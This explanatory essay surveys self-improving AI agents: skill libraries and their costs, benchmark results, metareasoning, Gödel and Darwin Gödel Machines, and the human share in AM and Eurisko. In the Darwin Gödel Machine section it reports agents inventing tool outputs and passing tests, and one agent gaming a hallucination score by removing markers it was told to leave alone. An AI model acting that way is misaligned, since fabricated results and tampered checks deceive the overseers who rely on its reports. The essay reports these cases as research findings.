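A search engine for skills usually measures the similarity of two vectors u and v by the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|). If each vector has 1,000 numbers, comparing a query with 34,000 skills takes about 34 million multiplications. An 8-billion-weight model does several hundred times as much arithmetic to produce one token. Approximate indexes are faster still because they examine only a small part of the library. They link each vector to some of its neighbours, and the search moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the query. The prompt doesn't grow with the library, because the harness adds only the few closest skills.

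PRODIGY's matcher found every rule whose conditions held and no others, which similarity search doesn't guarantee. Similarity search returns the five closest skills even if none is relevant, and it misses the right skill if five others score higher. A miss becomes more likely as the library grows. Suppose each irrelevant skill has a one in a thousand chance of scoring above the right one. In a library of 1,000 skills, about one will, so the right skill still makes the top five, but in a library of 34,000, about 34 will, and the right skill is almost certainly left out.

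In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured these errors in a collection of 34,198 real skills. They used tasks from SkillsBench, which come with human-curated skills. A single similarity search found 47.0% of the right skills in its top five. When Claude Opus 4.6 could write its own queries, inspect the results and search again, it found 65.5%. The researchers then measured how many tasks the model solved under increasingly realistic conditions.

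| Skills available to Claude Opus 4.6 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| Curated skills, with a free choice of which to load | 51.2% |
| Curated skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| Five skills the model found in the whole collection | 40.1% |
| The same, after removal of the curated skills | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

More than half of the 20-point benefit disappeared before the model had to search for skills. When it could choose which skills to load, it loaded all the curated ones in only 49% of attempts, and in 31% when distracting skills were also present. Two other models did slightly worse with general-purpose skills than with none. The 55.4% starting point is probably inflated, because some curated skills nearly give the solution. For a task about flood days, they included the data source, the address of the flood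 thresholds and code for the counting.

Extra computation can correct some of these errors. In another test, the model attempted the task, rewrote the skills it had found to suit that task, and then started again. This raised its score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the curated skills, but did not help when they were missing. Retrieval is therefore now limited by how accurately the agent chooses skills rather than by how long matching takes, and the agent can improve that accuracy only by spending more time.

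### How long a skill can be

Francis and Ram's condition for when learning helps applies to agents if we count tokens instead of matching time. Suppose a task takes 40 steps without a skill and 25 with it, and the model reads 2,000 tokens at each step. The skill saves 15 × 2,000 = 30,000 tokens. Once loaded, it stays in the prompt, so the model reads it at each of the 25 steps. The skill therefore reduces the total number of tokens read only if it is shorter than 30,000 / 25 = 1,200 tokens.

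That is about the median length of the instruction files in Li and colleagues' survey. Five such skills would raise the total from 80,000 tokens to 200,000, even though the task takes fewer steps.

Retrieval errors sharply reduce the allowance. Suppose the agent finds the right skill 60% of the time and otherwise follows a wrong one, taking 50 steps. The average is then 35 steps, and a skill breaks even at only 286 tokens.

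Caching makes longer skills affordable. The provider stores the model's intermediate results for the unchanged beginning of a prompt and charges less for those tokens. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, a skill costs full price at the first step and a tenth at the other 24, for a total of 3.4 times its length. It could then be about 8,800 tokens long. But caching also lowers the price of the steps a skill saves, so skipping them saves less money. If 1,500 of the 2,000 tokens at each step were cached, a step would cost as much as 650 full-price tokens, and the limit would fall to about 2,900. If skills are swapped in the middle of a task, the model also has to process everything after them again at full price. Caching also doesn't make a skill any less likely to mislead the model.

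### Skills that models write for themselves

In the first version of SkillsBench, from February 2026, Li and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and harness on 84 tasks. Curated skills raised the average score by 16.2 percentage points. When five of the combinations instead had to write their own guidance before each task, their average score was 1.3 points lower than with no skills.

A later version used 87 tasks and found that curated skills raised scores by 16.6 points, about the same as before. It changed the test of self-written skills so that one session wrote a skill without solving the task and a fresh session then used it. The three combinations tested this way scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did without skills.

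Li and colleagues examined some of these attempts. In one, the model had written that the coordinates of a 3D scan were in millimetres, and the next session used the conversion without checking it. The answer failed the test, though it passes a later version. In 10 of 12 attempts with Codex and Gemini, however, the agent never looked at the new skills. Unread skills can't explain a lower score, so part of the deficit must have another cause.

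These skills also came before any experience of the task, so they could contain little that the model didn't already know. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests skills based on experience. Its 180 tasks cover six environments, such as debugging code and processing documents, and are divided into 30 families. In each family, an agent first attempts three learning tasks. After an attempt, a separate model call can write or revise a skill, using a summary of what the agent did and the test results. The library is then frozen while the agent attempts three harder tasks. One puts the procedure in an unfamiliar context, one includes a tempting shortcut, and one requires several skills together.

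Claude Opus 4.6 solved 38.9% of the learning tasks without skills and 48.9% when it repeated them with its finished library. On the harder tasks, its score fell from 37.8% without skills to 32.2% with them. Eight of the ten models did worse on the harder tasks with self-written skills, one did better and one did the same. Most of these differences are only a few tasks out of 90, but their direction is fairly consistent.

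Agents did better with summaries of their earlier attempts than with the skills distilled from them. With the summaries, they solved 37.6% of the harder tasks on average, compared with about 35% with no help. The harness supplied summaries from the same family of tasks, so the agents didn't have to retrieve them. The loss must therefore come largely from how the skills were written. When Lei and colleagues required the models to add scripts or reference files at every revision, the libraries grew, but scores did not reliably improve. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 35.6% without skills to 27.8% with one of the largest libraries.

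SkillEvolBench also contains a modern case of PRODIGY's utility problem. Human-written skills that the agents could not revise added about 8 cents to the cost of each task and lowered the average score on the harder tasks by 2.4 points. Lei and colleagues deliberately left gaps in these skills, so the result is weak evidence about the best human-written ones.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a skill library adds anything to plain memory. Agents worked through sequences of 100 related tasks in fields such as law and finance, with feedback after each task. Across two models and three fields, agents that started each task afresh scored 0.469 on average, those that kept their history and feedback scored 0.585, and those that also maintained a skill library scored 0.582.

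The library tended to help on questions with exact answers, while history alone was usually better for open-ended ones. A hundred tasks may be too few to show the library's advantage, since a history eventually becomes too long to fit in the prompt. But adding skills to the library did not guarantee that a model would reuse them. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the study, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex and used them less often.

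Similar problems appear when an agent keeps its lessons in one long document, or playbook. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, gave the part that edits the playbook its own memory. Neither of two versions reliably improved the agent. With a smaller model, the playbook grew much larger and results got worse. Hu also audited 74 tasks from another benchmark that agents often failed, and found faults in the benchmark material for every task but clear mistakes by the agent in only 35. A loop that writes a lesson after every failure would therefore learn to work around faulty tests.

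Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *SkillLearnBench*. All the skill-writing methods they tried beat having no skills, though no method was always best and stronger models did not consistently write better skills. Comparing scores between papers is risky even when the benchmark has the same name. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), SkillsBench has replaced some of its tasks and changed the instructions or skills for others.

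### Deleting skills

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Library Drift* that when a skill library grows unmanaged, duplicates and outdated skills gradually crowd out useful ones, until the agent does worse than it would with no library. This can't explain the poor results in SkillsBench, although they say it does, because those agents wrote new skills for each task and never built up a library.

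Their remedy is a system called Ratchet, which they tested with Claude Opus 4.7 on 100 short Python problems that the model did not reliably solve. They used 60 problems for learning and kept 40 for evaluation. When at least three failures share a pattern, the model writes a skill, following a standing guide to how skills should look. For each problem, a router (another call to the model) chooses a skill or decides to use none. Each skill has a score,

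(successes − failures) / uses.

Ratchet deletes a skill if its score is −0.10 or lower after at least 100 uses, and it keeps at most 50 skills. Over 100 rounds, pass@1 on the evaluation problems rose from 0.258 to an average of 0.584 in the last ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues also changed one part of the system at a time.

| Version of Ratchet | Change in pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Standard | +0.328 |
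| Skills written but never shown to the model | +0.002 |
| Most similar skill inserted without the router's approval | +0.077 |
| No guide to writing skills | +0.187 |
| Limit of 100 skills instead of 50 | +0.317 |
| Deletion after 20 uses if the score is 0 or lower | −0.019 |

None of these versions let the library grow without limits or deletions, so the experiment doesn't directly show that unmanaged growth does harm. Doubling the limit hardly changed the average gain, though it made results vary more between runs. Letting the router reject a skill made a much larger difference. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that much of the damage comes from choosing badly among the available skills.

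Ratchet deleted 89 skills and ended with 50, so it kept about 36%, compared with roughly 20% for PRODIGY. But PRODIGY estimated what each rule saved, while Ratchet's score doesn't reflect how the model would have done without the skill. If a skill raises the success rate on hard problems from 10% to 40%, its score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so Ratchet deletes it. A skill that lowers the success rate on easy problems from 90% to 70% scores 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so Ratchet keeps it.

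A skill's effect is also harder to measure than a rule's matching time, because the same model can pass or fail the same problem by chance. A skill that succeeds half the time has a true score of 0, and the strict deletion rule in the table has a 59% chance of deleting it after 20 uses. The standard deletion rule has an 18% chance of doing so after 100. In that experiment, the strict rule left only two skills. An agent that repeats the same problems for 100 rounds can easily use a skill 100 times, but many skills in ordinary work would never be used that often.

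### Where self-written skills have worked

The clearest recent success is Recursa, a system that learned to answer questions about the files of a fictional law firm. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) divided 250 tasks into 150 for learning and 100 for testing. An answer counted as fully correct only if another language model judged that it met every criterion on a list. The share of fully correct answers on the test tasks rose from 30% to 55% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 35% to 46% with Qwen3.8-Flash.

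Recursa first surveys the firm's 9,288 files and practises on questions it writes itself. For DeepSeek, this produced 14 skills, including a guide to where documents are. These skills cut the number of steps and the tokens read by about a fifth to a quarter, but hardly changed accuracy. Several copies of the model then work on different groups of learning tasks and propose edits. Before keeping an edit, Recursa repeats the tasks the edit should fix and a sample of tasks the agent already passed. It then merges the results, which left 32 skills after the first round.

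The 55% comes from the second of five rounds. The first round scored higher on the learning tasks but only 48% on the test tasks, so the 55% may partly reflect the choice of round. But 48% is still a large improvement on 30%.

Recursa differs from the less successful loops in four ways. Its skills contain facts about one firm that the model could not have known beforehand, whereas the SkillsBench agents wrote mostly from what they already knew. Recursa tests its edits before keeping them, while SkillEvolBench adds them without a trial. Recursa's test tasks concern the same firm as its learning tasks, while SkillEvolBench deliberately changes the conditions. Recursa's library also has only 32 skills, so finding the right one is fairly easy. No experiment has varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear which matters most. Recursa's success also doesn't show that retrieval would work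 in a much larger library.

Storing whole solutions can also work. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents For Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian had an agent save its successful attempts and retrieve similar ones at each decision. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, accuracy rose from 73% to 89% as the collection grew without deletions. Combining two kinds of curation raised it to 93%. One runs several collections in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. The other keeps, for each learning task, the solution that has most often led to success when retrieved, so this step never discards the only example of a hard task. The result is consistent with SkillEvolBench's finding that a record of what worked can be more useful than a model's summary of the lesson.

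### Moving skills into the weights

Training a model on its skills would remove the need to search for them and reread them. Sarukkai and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on the examples their agent had collected, and it was about as accurate as the agent that looked them up. The weights can therefore replace the library when the examples come from one kind of task.

This saves computation only if the agent needs the skill often enough. If a model must see a 1,200-token skill 1,000 times, as in the experiments on storing facts, and training on a token takes three times the arithmetic of reading it, then learning the skill takes as much computation as reading 3.6 million tokens. The agent in the earlier example reads 30,000 tokens of skill text per task, so it would take about 120 tasks to recover the computation spent on training, or about 880 with caching. These figures are rough because a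 procedure may need more or less repetition than a fact.

Zhu and colleagues left Recursa's weights unchanged, but they propose using its library as training data later. Testing the skills before training on them makes sense, because the loop can easily discard a bad skill while it is still text, whereas a single skill is hard to remove from a trained model.

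## The cost of reasoning about one's own reasoning

An agent with a skill library has to choose which skill to load, and a careful one also tests each new skill before keeping it. Choosing and testing are metalevel overhead, separate from the task itself, like deciding how long to think or which edits to the system's own code to keep.

Such decisions can lead to a regress, because a program that reasons about how to reason could also reason about how best to do that. Suppose each level takes a fraction f of the time of the level below. The total time is then the task time multiplied by 1 + f + f² + … = 1/(1 − f). If f is 0.1, all the higher levels together add 11%. If f is 0.5, they double the time, and if every level takes as long as the one below, the program never finishes deciding. A designer therefore has to make each level much faster than the one below or limit the number of levels.

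### Rules that choose among rules

PRODIGY limited reasoning about its own reasoning to one level. Its control rules chose among operators, but it had no rules for choosing among the control rules, so it had to test them all.

Soar allowed more levels, because work on a subgoal could reach an impasse of its own. To break a tie between operators, Soar could try each one and look at the result. If every state offers three tied operators and Soar looks four moves ahead, a single choice takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 trial moves. Chunking let Soar avoid repeating this deliberation, but matching the learned rules used up some of the time saved.

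### When more thinking is worth the delay

In the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that a program should treat a computation like any other action, and carry it out only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. A computation helps only by changing what the program does next. Its net value is therefore

E[max U(a | result)] − max U(a) − T.

Here U(a) is the expected utility of action a given present knowledge, U(a | result) is its expected utility once the computation's result is known, E averages over the possible results, and T is the utility lost to the delay.

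Suppose action A is worth 10, while action B is worth 14 with probability 1/4 and 6 with probability 3/4, which averages 8. Without further computation, the program picks A and gets 10. If it first works out B's true value, it gets 14 a quarter of the time and 10 otherwise, or 11 on average. The computation is worth doing if the delay reduces the payoff by less than 1. If B could be worth at most 9, the same computation would be useless however fast it was, since the program would choose A anyway.

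Estimating these quantities also takes time. Russell and Wefald stopped the regress by using rough estimates that were quick to compute. They typically considered one computation at a time and assumed that the program would act right after it. With this shortcut, a program can miss two computations that are useful only together.

### A machine that waits for a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine in *Goedel Machines* (2003). The machine runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a search for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its goal, the information it has about its environment, and its own code, including the code of the proof search. It rewrites itself only after proving that switching to the new code now has higher expected utility than leaving the present code running.

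If left in place, the present code would go on searching and might find a better rewrite later, so the proof has to take those later rewrites into account. This requirement let Schmidhuber prove that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms. It also removes the regress, because a rewrite may change the proof search itself and one comparison covers every level.

The machine must prove that a rewrite is useful before making it. Some useful rewrites have no such proof, because of Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal systems, and others have proofs that the machine would take far too long to find. Its initial proof search is optimal only in its order of growth, which ignores constant factors that can be enormous. For example, if a search of this kind halves a program's share of the time for every extra bit of length, a 100-bit program that needs one second to write out the proof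 will finish after about 10³⁰ seconds.

### Learning when to stop

A trained language model needs no separate calculation to determine whether to continue reasoning. At each token, the same forward pass gives the probabilities of continuing to reason, calling a tool or beginning the answer. This metalevel choice is part of the policy, and most of the computation it requires now happens during training.

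How long the model learns to reason depends on the reward. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and each token subtracts 0.00001. If 5,000 more tokens raise the chance of success from 60% to 70%, they add 0.10 to the expected reward and subtract 0.05, so training favours the longer answer. If they raise it only to 62%, they add just 0.02, and training favours the shorter one. Training thus applies Russell and Wefald's rule on average over many problems instead of working it out for each. Plain RLVR has no length penalty, so its reward doesn't favour stopping early unless the model would otherwise hit a length limit.

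*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on held-out tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering jobs. The developer sets the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

| Harness | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
| Found by automated search | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

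In the standard harness, the model at low effort stopped too soon on many tasks. In the better harness, raising effort from medium to high did not improve results on average. The right amount of reasoning therefore depends on the harness as well as the task, and a person still has to set it.

More thinking can also do harm, as in the earlier examples of unaided self-correction and of a model that wrote until it hit the length limit. Still, Chen, Wang and Qu cite research in which using extra computation for revision and search while answering helped more than using the same amount for a larger model. Learning has greatly reduced the computation a system needs to control its own reasoning, but it has not made that control reliable.

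### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A loop that rewrites its own code has to decide whether each change is an improvement, which takes more work. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof that Schmidhuber required with a test. They argue that the benefit of most changes is impossible to prove in practice, since even a tool for running tests may help one agent and confuse another.

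Their system starts from a simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never change, and keeps an archive of every working version. Each of the 80 rounds goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, with a weight of s/(1 + n). Here n is the number of working children the parent already has, and s = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))), where α is its score. An agent that solves 50% of tasks has a weight of 0.5 with no children and 0.1 with four, while one that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of 0.05.
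2. Another model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, the most promising agents get another 140.
5. Every working child enters the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

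On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts and pick the best. The agent found on SWE-bench also raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%. The agent found on Polyglot added little more than one point to the scores of other models.

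Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether improving the improver mattered by running a version in which the original agent made all the edits. It achieved about three-fifths of the full system's gain, reaching 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on the Polyglot subset. A self-editing version that always modified the current best agent did about as well, at 39.7% and 30.0%. Self-editing therefore seems to help, but only with a good way of choosing which agent to modify.

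The full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the run with the frozen improver cost $10,000. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. In the full run, 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code, so testing them all on 60 tasks would cost about $14,000. With the frozen improver, 26 agents (32.5%) could, which brings the figure to $9,100. Most of the money evidently went on tests, and the better improver cost more mainly because it produced more agents worth testing. Pu and colleagues recommend reporting the effect of a changed improver separately from the total cost, and here the better improver had the higher total cost.

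When its context grew very long, the model behind the agents sometimes invented test results, writing out a command and its output as plain text without running anything. In one case it wrote a full report of six passing tests. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own account, explains that such a log stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later proceeded as though its changes had passed. The benchmark's own tests still determined the score, which limited the damage.

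The developers then asked the system to fix this fault. They inserted markers wherever the agent really used a tool, and lowered its score if the markers appeared in the model's own text, a sign that it was imitating a tool call. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 honestly, through changes such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two edits by removing the markers, which it had been told to leave alone. The developers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, which cheated more often when they could see it.

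### Five thousand tasks for two points

Smaller improvements take more test tasks to detect. If a version solves a share p of tasks, its measured score on n independent tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If two versions each solve a share p and are tested on separate sets of n tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n), which is about √(0.5/n) when both solve about half.

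For a difference of 2 points to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.01. Then 0.5/n = 0.0001, so each version must be tested on n = 5,000 tasks. Detecting the difference reliably would take more, because with 5,000 tasks a true difference of 2 points would reach two standard errors only about half the time.

| True difference | Tasks for each version | Cost of testing both at $350 per 60 tasks |
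|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 50 | $580 |
| 10 points | 200 | $2,300 |
| 5 points | 800 | $9,300 |
| 2 points | 5,000 | $58,000 |

A single comparison precise enough to detect a 2-point difference would cost more than two full runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The version of SWE-bench it used has only 500 tasks, and repeating them would measure how well an agent does on those 500, not on new ones.

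Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. If the versions disagree on a share D of the tasks, detecting a difference of d takes about 4D/d² tasks. With D at 10% and d at 2 points, that is 1,000 tasks instead of 5,000. Cheap tasks also help, and 60 Polyglot tasks cost only $5 with the smaller model used there. But even with both remedies, the number of tasks needed to confirm a typical gain quadruples whenever that gain halves, because the formula divides by d².

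By this standard, the evidence for an advantage over the frozen improver is only moderately strong. The 11-point lead on SWE-bench, with 200 tasks per agent, is a little over two standard errors. The 10-point lead on the 50 Polyglot tasks is about one standard error, although three repeated runs of the full system averaged 40.7%.

A loop can work without confirming that every edit is an improvement, though, because an archive keeps doubtful versions available. Choosing a bad version to edit wastes one round but doesn't destroy the others. In Russell and Wefald's terms, another test is worth running only if its result could change which agent the loop edits or returns.

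### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, get more out of each test by estimating an agent's promise from the combined results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 4 tasks out of 10 and its two children solve 7 and 8, while another agent solves 6 and its two children solve 3 each. The second agent scores higher on its own, but the first has the higher combined score, with 19 successes out of 30 against 12.

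The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can drop a weak one early. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests it has about 55 agents, with an average of about 15 tests each. To choose which agent to edit, it draws a random value for each from a distribution based on the successes and failures of that agent's family, and picks the agent with the highest value. Families with few tests have a wide spread of values, so their agents are still sometimes chosen.

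The pooled estimate predicted the quality of an agent's best descendant much more accurately than the Darwin machine's scores did, with correlations of 0.78 against 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.63 against 0.38 on Polyglot. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. If every agent counts equally, the SWE-bench gap narrows to 0.51 against 0.41. Running 800 tests on SWE-bench took 517 processor-hours instead of 1,231, partly because the system never waits for one job to finish before starting another. The final agents' scores were much closer, at 56.7% and 53.3%, a difference of two tasks out of 60. A larger run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%, which is more convincing.

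Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of a family's prospects would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. Their theorem assumes that proofs use none of the budget, whereas Schmidhuber's original analysis counted proofs against it. The equivalence therefore holds only if we ignore the main use of resources at the metalevel.

Another successor improves the edits themselves. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show the editor two recorded attempts instead of one, either by the same agent on different tasks or by two branches of the archive on the same task. The records already exist, so this needs no further tests. After 200 tests and 24 edits, the agent solved 93.2% of the Polyglot subset and scored 78.3% on SWE-bench, compared with 77.9% and 73.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

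Spreading 200 tests over 25 agents gives each agent eight, so a single agent's score has a standard error of about 18 points. A control run without comparisons between branches gives an idea of the noise. It scored 74.6%, below the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither kind of comparison. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the expense limited them to a few runs.

Changing the judge during the search also adds computation, because scores from the old judge no longer count and earlier results must be re-scored. A loop that re-scored everything after each of 1,000 tests would do about 500,000 re-scorings. Iacob and colleagues replace judges only at checkpoints that get further and further apart. If each checkpoint comes ρ times as late as the one before, re-scoring takes at most ρB/(ρ − 1) evaluations for a budget of B, which is 2,000 when B is 1,000 and ρ is 2.

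### Letting the improver edit itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the part of the improver that reads a failure and proposes what to change is fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hyperagents* that adding a second improver to work on this part would only repeat the problem, because the second improver would itself be fixed. They instead use the meta-agent described earlier, which can edit itself.

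This matters most outside programming. A coding agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing itself, but getting better at writing poetry doesn't help an agent edit itself. In the experiments, the improvers added persistent memory and performance tracking to themselves. Improvers developed on paper reviewing and robotics also produced better agents for grading mathematics. Nearly all of this benefit came from the improver rather than the task agent transferred with it.

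The regress still ends at something people wrote. The main experiments kept the rule for choosing parents, the evaluation and the language model fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Does a loop need a model of itself?

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes that lasting self-improvement requires self-modelling above some threshold. It starts from John von Neumann's claim that an automaton below a certain complexity can build only simpler ones, while one above it can build its equal or better. His self-reproducing automaton had two parts, a machine and a tape describing the machine.

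The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can obtain its own source code and compute with it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use this result to construct a program that simulates itself and modifies what it simulates. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. In their view, today's language models have only "quasi-introspection" because they lack complete access to their own workings. This limitation may be one reason so many loops level off after a few rounds.

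The construction shows that such a program can exist, but it doesn't show that a loop needs one. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang call introspection a candidate necessary condition within their formal setting, and they give no number for the threshold. Whether a system has a complete description of itself also depends on what counts as the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can read every line of their own harness, so they have a complete description of it, but they have no complete description of their weights that they can use.

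Biological evolution is a counterexample to the broad version of the claim. More complex organisms evolved from simpler ones through variation and selection, without any organism simulating its own genome. Self-modifying agents similarly try variants of themselves and keep those that score well on benchmarks.

A self-model could still lower the cost of testing edits by rejecting bad ones first. A rough prediction might achieve this, but a complete simulation wouldn't, because simulating a run step by step takes at least as much computation as the run itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, the 39 agents that could no longer edit code failed within their first 10 tasks, so predicting all of those failures would have saved only about $2,300 of the run's $22,000 cost. Predicting which of the 41 working agents were better than their parents would have saved more.

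## What people contribute to loops that look autonomous

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, but people chose its benchmarks and wrote the rule that picks which agent to edit. Most loops rely on contributions like these, and published descriptions often leave some of them out. How well a loop would run without people depends on what they contribute and how often they have to contribute it. Researchers argued about people's contributions to AM long before language models existed.

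### What AM's description left out

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, used AM to illustrate a wider fault in their field. Researchers were building large, impressive programs without stating clearly what theory the programs contained, which gave others little to build on. By Lenat's account, AM made its discoveries with a simple control loop and a few hundred separate heuristics. Ritchie and Hanna concluded that this account did not explain the discoveries. Rowe and Partridge (1993), in *Creativity*, summarize their main points:

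- The control structure was less uniform than Lenat had said, and many supposedly separate heuristics seemed to sit together in large blocks of Lisp.
- AM's links between concepts were confusing. Multiplication was a generalization of squaring, for example, yet both were also examples of numerical functions.
- Some of AM's most interesting results depended on rules containing "special purpose hacks" that Lenat did not describe.
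- Renaming a concept raised its worth, so the user helped to steer the search.

The hacks are the most serious concern, because a programmer who already knows about prime numbers can write code that leads the program to them. Rowe and Partridge find it easy to suspect that Lenat did this.

Lenat conceded many of the details. A single piece of code often corresponded to three published rules, so AM had about 150 rules instead of 243, and some were very big. He also agreed that reporting should be better. But he denied that the hacks favoured particular discoveries. He said that by "hacks" he meant knowledge about writing and testing small programs in Interlisp, his dialect of Lisp, and that none of it was specific to mathematics. Lenat and Brown's reply, printed directly after the critique, also traced AM's success to the fit between Lisp and mathematics.

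This reply answers the suspicion of cheating but largely concedes the main complaint. If much of AM's power came from the way it wrote and tested small programs, people who read only the published heuristics could not have known what made it succeed.

Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, suspected that even the heuristics mattered little, because AM's operations for making concepts generated a space already dense in interesting mathematics. Weimin Shen at Carnegie Mellon had found a set of operations that, applied by brute force, produced addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and several other concepts. If Dietterich was right, much of the credit for AM's discoveries belongs to the person who chose its operations.

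People can now examine the hacks for themselves. Lenat's thesis named the files that held AM, and in 2023 a programmer searched for those names and found the code in a public archive of old Stanford files, according to White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*.

How much AM's user contributed is harder to settle. Lenat maintains in *Evaluating AM* that every discovery he reports came from an unguided run, and that the best possible guidance would have made AM only two or three times as fast. Guidance could also fail, as when a user told AM that sets were more interesting than numbers and it still found nothing deeper than the basic laws of finite sets. But Lenat admits that a person had to finish AM's best examples. In one, AM found a regularity in the prime factors of its highly divisible numbers, and Lenat then developed the theory.

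People also contribute more subtly, by naming concepts. Haase pointed out that Lenat supplied the meaning when he renamed AM's "Bags-of-Ts" as "Numbers". Naming a concept also raised its worth, so it could influence what AM did next, though Lenat may not have counted it as guidance.

### Dividing the credit for the Traveller fleets

Lenat was unusually open about his share in Eurisko's tournament victories. He put the credit at about 60% for himself and 40% for Eurisko, and added that neither could have won alone. He wrote 146 concepts by hand, each about half a page long, to describe the game, its weapons and the simulation of battles, and he gave the program a starting fleet. Eurisko then ran for 1,300 hours of computer time. About every 12 hours, Lenat reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. At that rate,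 he did about 108 reviews.

Eurisko found a winning design that was not implicit in what Lenat supplied. His starting fleet had 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had used a mathematical model to arrive at much the same fleet, and most of the other players brought something similar. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. The program also made use of accidents. In one simulated battle, the only survivor on one side was a lifeboat that nothing could hit, round after round. Eurisko made it a rule to include such a ship, then searched for a design that could destroy one.

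Some of what Eurisko learned also remained useful after the rules changed. It had found that the best choice was usually near an extreme but not at it, such as 96 ships when the limit was 100. For the 1982 tournament, it used this heuristic to design a ship with practically no defence, which filled a key role in the new fleet.

Lenat credits Eurisko with all the innovative designs and with recognizing the significance of most of them. During the runs he contributed judgment, by recognizing the significance of the rest and catching flawed rules that Eurisko would have wasted a great deal of time on before correcting them. The 60/40 split of credit is an impression, however. A second run without the morning reviews would have measured his contribution by showing how much longer Eurisko took or how much worse its fleet was.

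### A ledger for any loop

Chen, Wang and Qu classify modern loops by who validates an improvement. In some, a person reviews every change. In others, an automatic check scores the changes while people audit the results, and in a closed loop nobody reviews anything. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey belong to the middle group. But validation was only one of the things Lenat did for Eurisko. A fuller ledger has six entries:

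- starting knowledge, which is whatever the system has before the first round
- the choice of problems
- the check that scores the results
- the code around the model, or around the heuristics in an older program
- the rescue of failed runs, by restarting them, repairing them or removing what went wrong
- the selection of results to report

The table lists what people contributed to Eurisko and two modern systems. Absolute Zero is the "zero-data" self-play system that writes its own Python problems. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs by evolution. A person gives it a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. Language models then propose edits, and a database stores good and varied versions for use in later prompts.

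| Entry | Eurisko in Traveller | Absolute Zero | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | General heuristics, 146 new concepts and a fleet | A pretrained base model and one trivial program | Pretrained Gemini models and a working program |
| Choice of problems | Lenat chose the game | The model writes problems of three types that people defined | People choose each problem |
| The check | Simulated battles, plus Lenat's reviews | Running the Python code | A scoring function that people write for each problem |
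| Code around it | Lenat wrote it, and Eurisko could edit most of it | Developers wrote it | Developers wrote it |
| Rescue of failed runs | Lenat removed bad heuristics about twice a day of machine time | Developers, between runs | Users, by revising the program or the scoring function |
| Selection of results | Lenat, though the tournaments were public | Developers | Developers |

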